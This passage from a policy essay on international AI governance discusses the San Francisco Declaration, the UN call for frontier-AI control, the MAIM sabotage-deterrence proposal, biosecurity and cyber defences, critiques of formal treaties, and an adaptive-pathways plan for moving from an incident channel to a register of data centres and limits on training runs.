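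The San Francisco Declaration, which the State Department announced on 15 November, is the newest agreement of this kind. According to VOA, the United States signed it with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. All ten take part in Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains. The signatories oppose smuggling and want to protect the ports, energy systems and computer networks that AI supply chains depend on. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, and the Netherlands, where ASML is based, did not sign. Each government still has to write and enforce its own export rules.

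These measures may make cooperation with China harder. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures after the United States tightened its chip rules on 16 November. The presidents still met three days later and promised to work together on AI, so chip restrictions and cooperation can coexist for now. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Beijing has little reason to accept such an arrangement permanently.

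During the UN General Assembly in September, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which neither the United States nor China signed. The Tribune reports that the leaders want companies to publish safety protocols, backed by mandatory testing and outside review, and want governments to report serious incidents to one another. They also want the UN to consider a body that could verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

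The Call doesn't depend on Washington and Beijing trusting each other. Its signatories could agree on a definition of an incident or bar companies from selling untested models in their markets, but they can't stop a training run in California or Hangzhou. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the Call and the San Francisco Declaration, so they are well placed to press for incident reporting within the American-led group.

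### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could restrain each other without an agreement. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that saw a rival nearing dominance through AI would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks on training runs and then, if necessary, with attacks on power plants and data centres. A government that expected such sabotage would have less reason to seek dominance through AI.

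MAIM doesn't need the rival's consent or a government that can control its developers, but it relies heavily on the visibility and timing assumptions. A nuclear power can deter an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards, whereas a state that relies on sabotage has to find the project and act before it succeeds. Suppose a state finds 70% of rival projects in time, is willing to attack 70% of those, and stops 80% of the projects it attacks. It would stop about 39% of them overall. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, that chance of being stopped could deter a government that expected a modest gain but not one that expected to dominate the world.

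A state could also attack by mistake. A large new data centre might only serve customers, while a rival's breakthrough could be a better algorithm that no satellite can see. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities, which would reduce the harm from a mistake but not its likelihood. Even a successful attack would mostly just delay the developer, which would still have its staff and probably a copy of the weights.

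### Defences that work whoever builds the system

Some protections don't depend on any of the five assumptions. A hospital that has patched a flaw in its software is safe from attacks on that flaw, whether the attacker used an American model, a Chinese one or no AI at all. Installing patches quickly matters more than it used to, because AI can turn a published patch into a working attack on anyone who hasn't installed it.

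Companies that make DNA to order can help prevent biological attacks by checking both the sequence and the customer. This defence needs constant updating. In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Better ventilation and stockpiles of masks would also help against any airborne disease, whether natural or engineered.

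These defences address the misuse of released open-weight models, which a treaty on large training runs would do little about, but they don't prevent anyone from building a more capable model. MIRI's drafters would add that people can't prepare for every attack by a system much smarter than humans, and the drafters are probably right if such a system is possible.

### Objections

The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, supports talking to China about AI but opposes formal agreements. Its *AI Dialogue with China* cites two treaties under which states that kept their promises lost ground to one that didn't. Japan's fellow signatories of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty planned their fleets around its limits, and were poorly prepared when Japan withdrew in 1934. The Soviet Union secretly built biological weapons after signing the treaty that banned them. R Street thinks an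 AI agreement would fare worse because AI has no equivalent of a ship's tonnage, and a model's number of parameters is a poor measure of its abilities. It also warns that Treasury officials might agree to technical limits in order to have something to announce at a summit.

The biological weapons example is a strong argument against rules on the purpose of AI research. The naval example is weaker, because Japan gave the two years' notice the treaty required and its rivals had time to respond. The main treaty drafts also count chips and FLOP, not parameters. More importantly, R Street's argument applies mainly to limits on development, and most interim arrangements contain none. R Street also supports crisis channels and voluntary norms. Its argument is stronger against a register, since an honest country would disclose more than a dishonest one. But private researchers already publish the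 location and estimated power of many large American data centres, so the United States might give up less than it gained.

Others worry that weak measures will replace strong ones. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself. After the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty moved tests underground and radioactive fallout declined, the public had less reason to demand a complete ban. Governments didn't finish negotiating one until 1996, and it still hasn't entered into force. A hotline could ease the pressure for limits on AI in the same way. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump said before the September summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". In November he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in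 Military Action, Bessent Says*, but the two governments have announced none.

European arms control offers a more hopeful precedent. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, states had only to announce military exercises of more than 25,000 troops. In Stockholm in 1986, the same states agreed to accept up to three on-site inspections a year, which the host couldn't refuse. The INF Treaty followed in 1987 with far more intrusive inspections. The early measures may not have caused the later ones, because Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in between, but they gave officials some experience to build on when the politics changed.

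A hotline also can't displace a treaty that was never within reach. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's modest results may be close to the most that current relations allow. If they are right, rejecting weak measures would realistically mean having none in the next year or two.

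### Moving from one arrangement to the next

Governments can reduce the risk of getting stuck with weak measures by deciding in advance what would make them replace those measures. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues describe a way to do this in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013), using water management in the Rhine delta as their example. Planners there don't know how fast the climate will change, so for each measure they work out its tipping point, the conditions under which it would stop meeting its goals. They then map which measures could replace it and choose signposts that give enough warning to switch.

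A pathway for AI might look like this, with an invented deadline:

| Arrangement in place | Signpost | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Both countries require developers to report incidents, and the channel passes a joint exercise | Add a register of large data centres, with visits |
| Incident channel | Still not operating at the end of 2027 | Rely more on coalition measures and keep informal contacts open |
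| Register and visits | Untraced chips fall below 1.5%, and workload checks survive attack tests | Limit the largest training runs at declared sites |
| Register and visits | Scattered training passes 10²⁴ FLOP | Put more effort into purchase records and whistleblower protection |
| Any | Strong evidence of a breakout, or a disaster caused by AI | Temporarily shut down large data centres while inspectors investigate |

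Cyber and biological defences would continue at every stage, since they would still be needed whichever signposts were reached. Work on verification equipment has to start years before the stage that needs it.

The comparison with water management has an important limit because a government, unlike the sea, can deliberately avoid meeting the condition for a next step it dislikes. For example, China or the United States could keep the incident channel barely working to prevent talks from moving on to a register. A fixed date for deciding on the register, regardless of the channel's state, would at least make the delay visible.

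Haasnoot and colleagues also want planners to check whether a measure taken now would rule out a better one later. Chip controls may do this. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own supply. He thinks China is probably many years behind. If the controls speed up that effort, they slow China down now but make its chips harder to count later. A register agreed while China still depends partly on foreign chips would therefore be easier to check than one agreed after that dependence ends.
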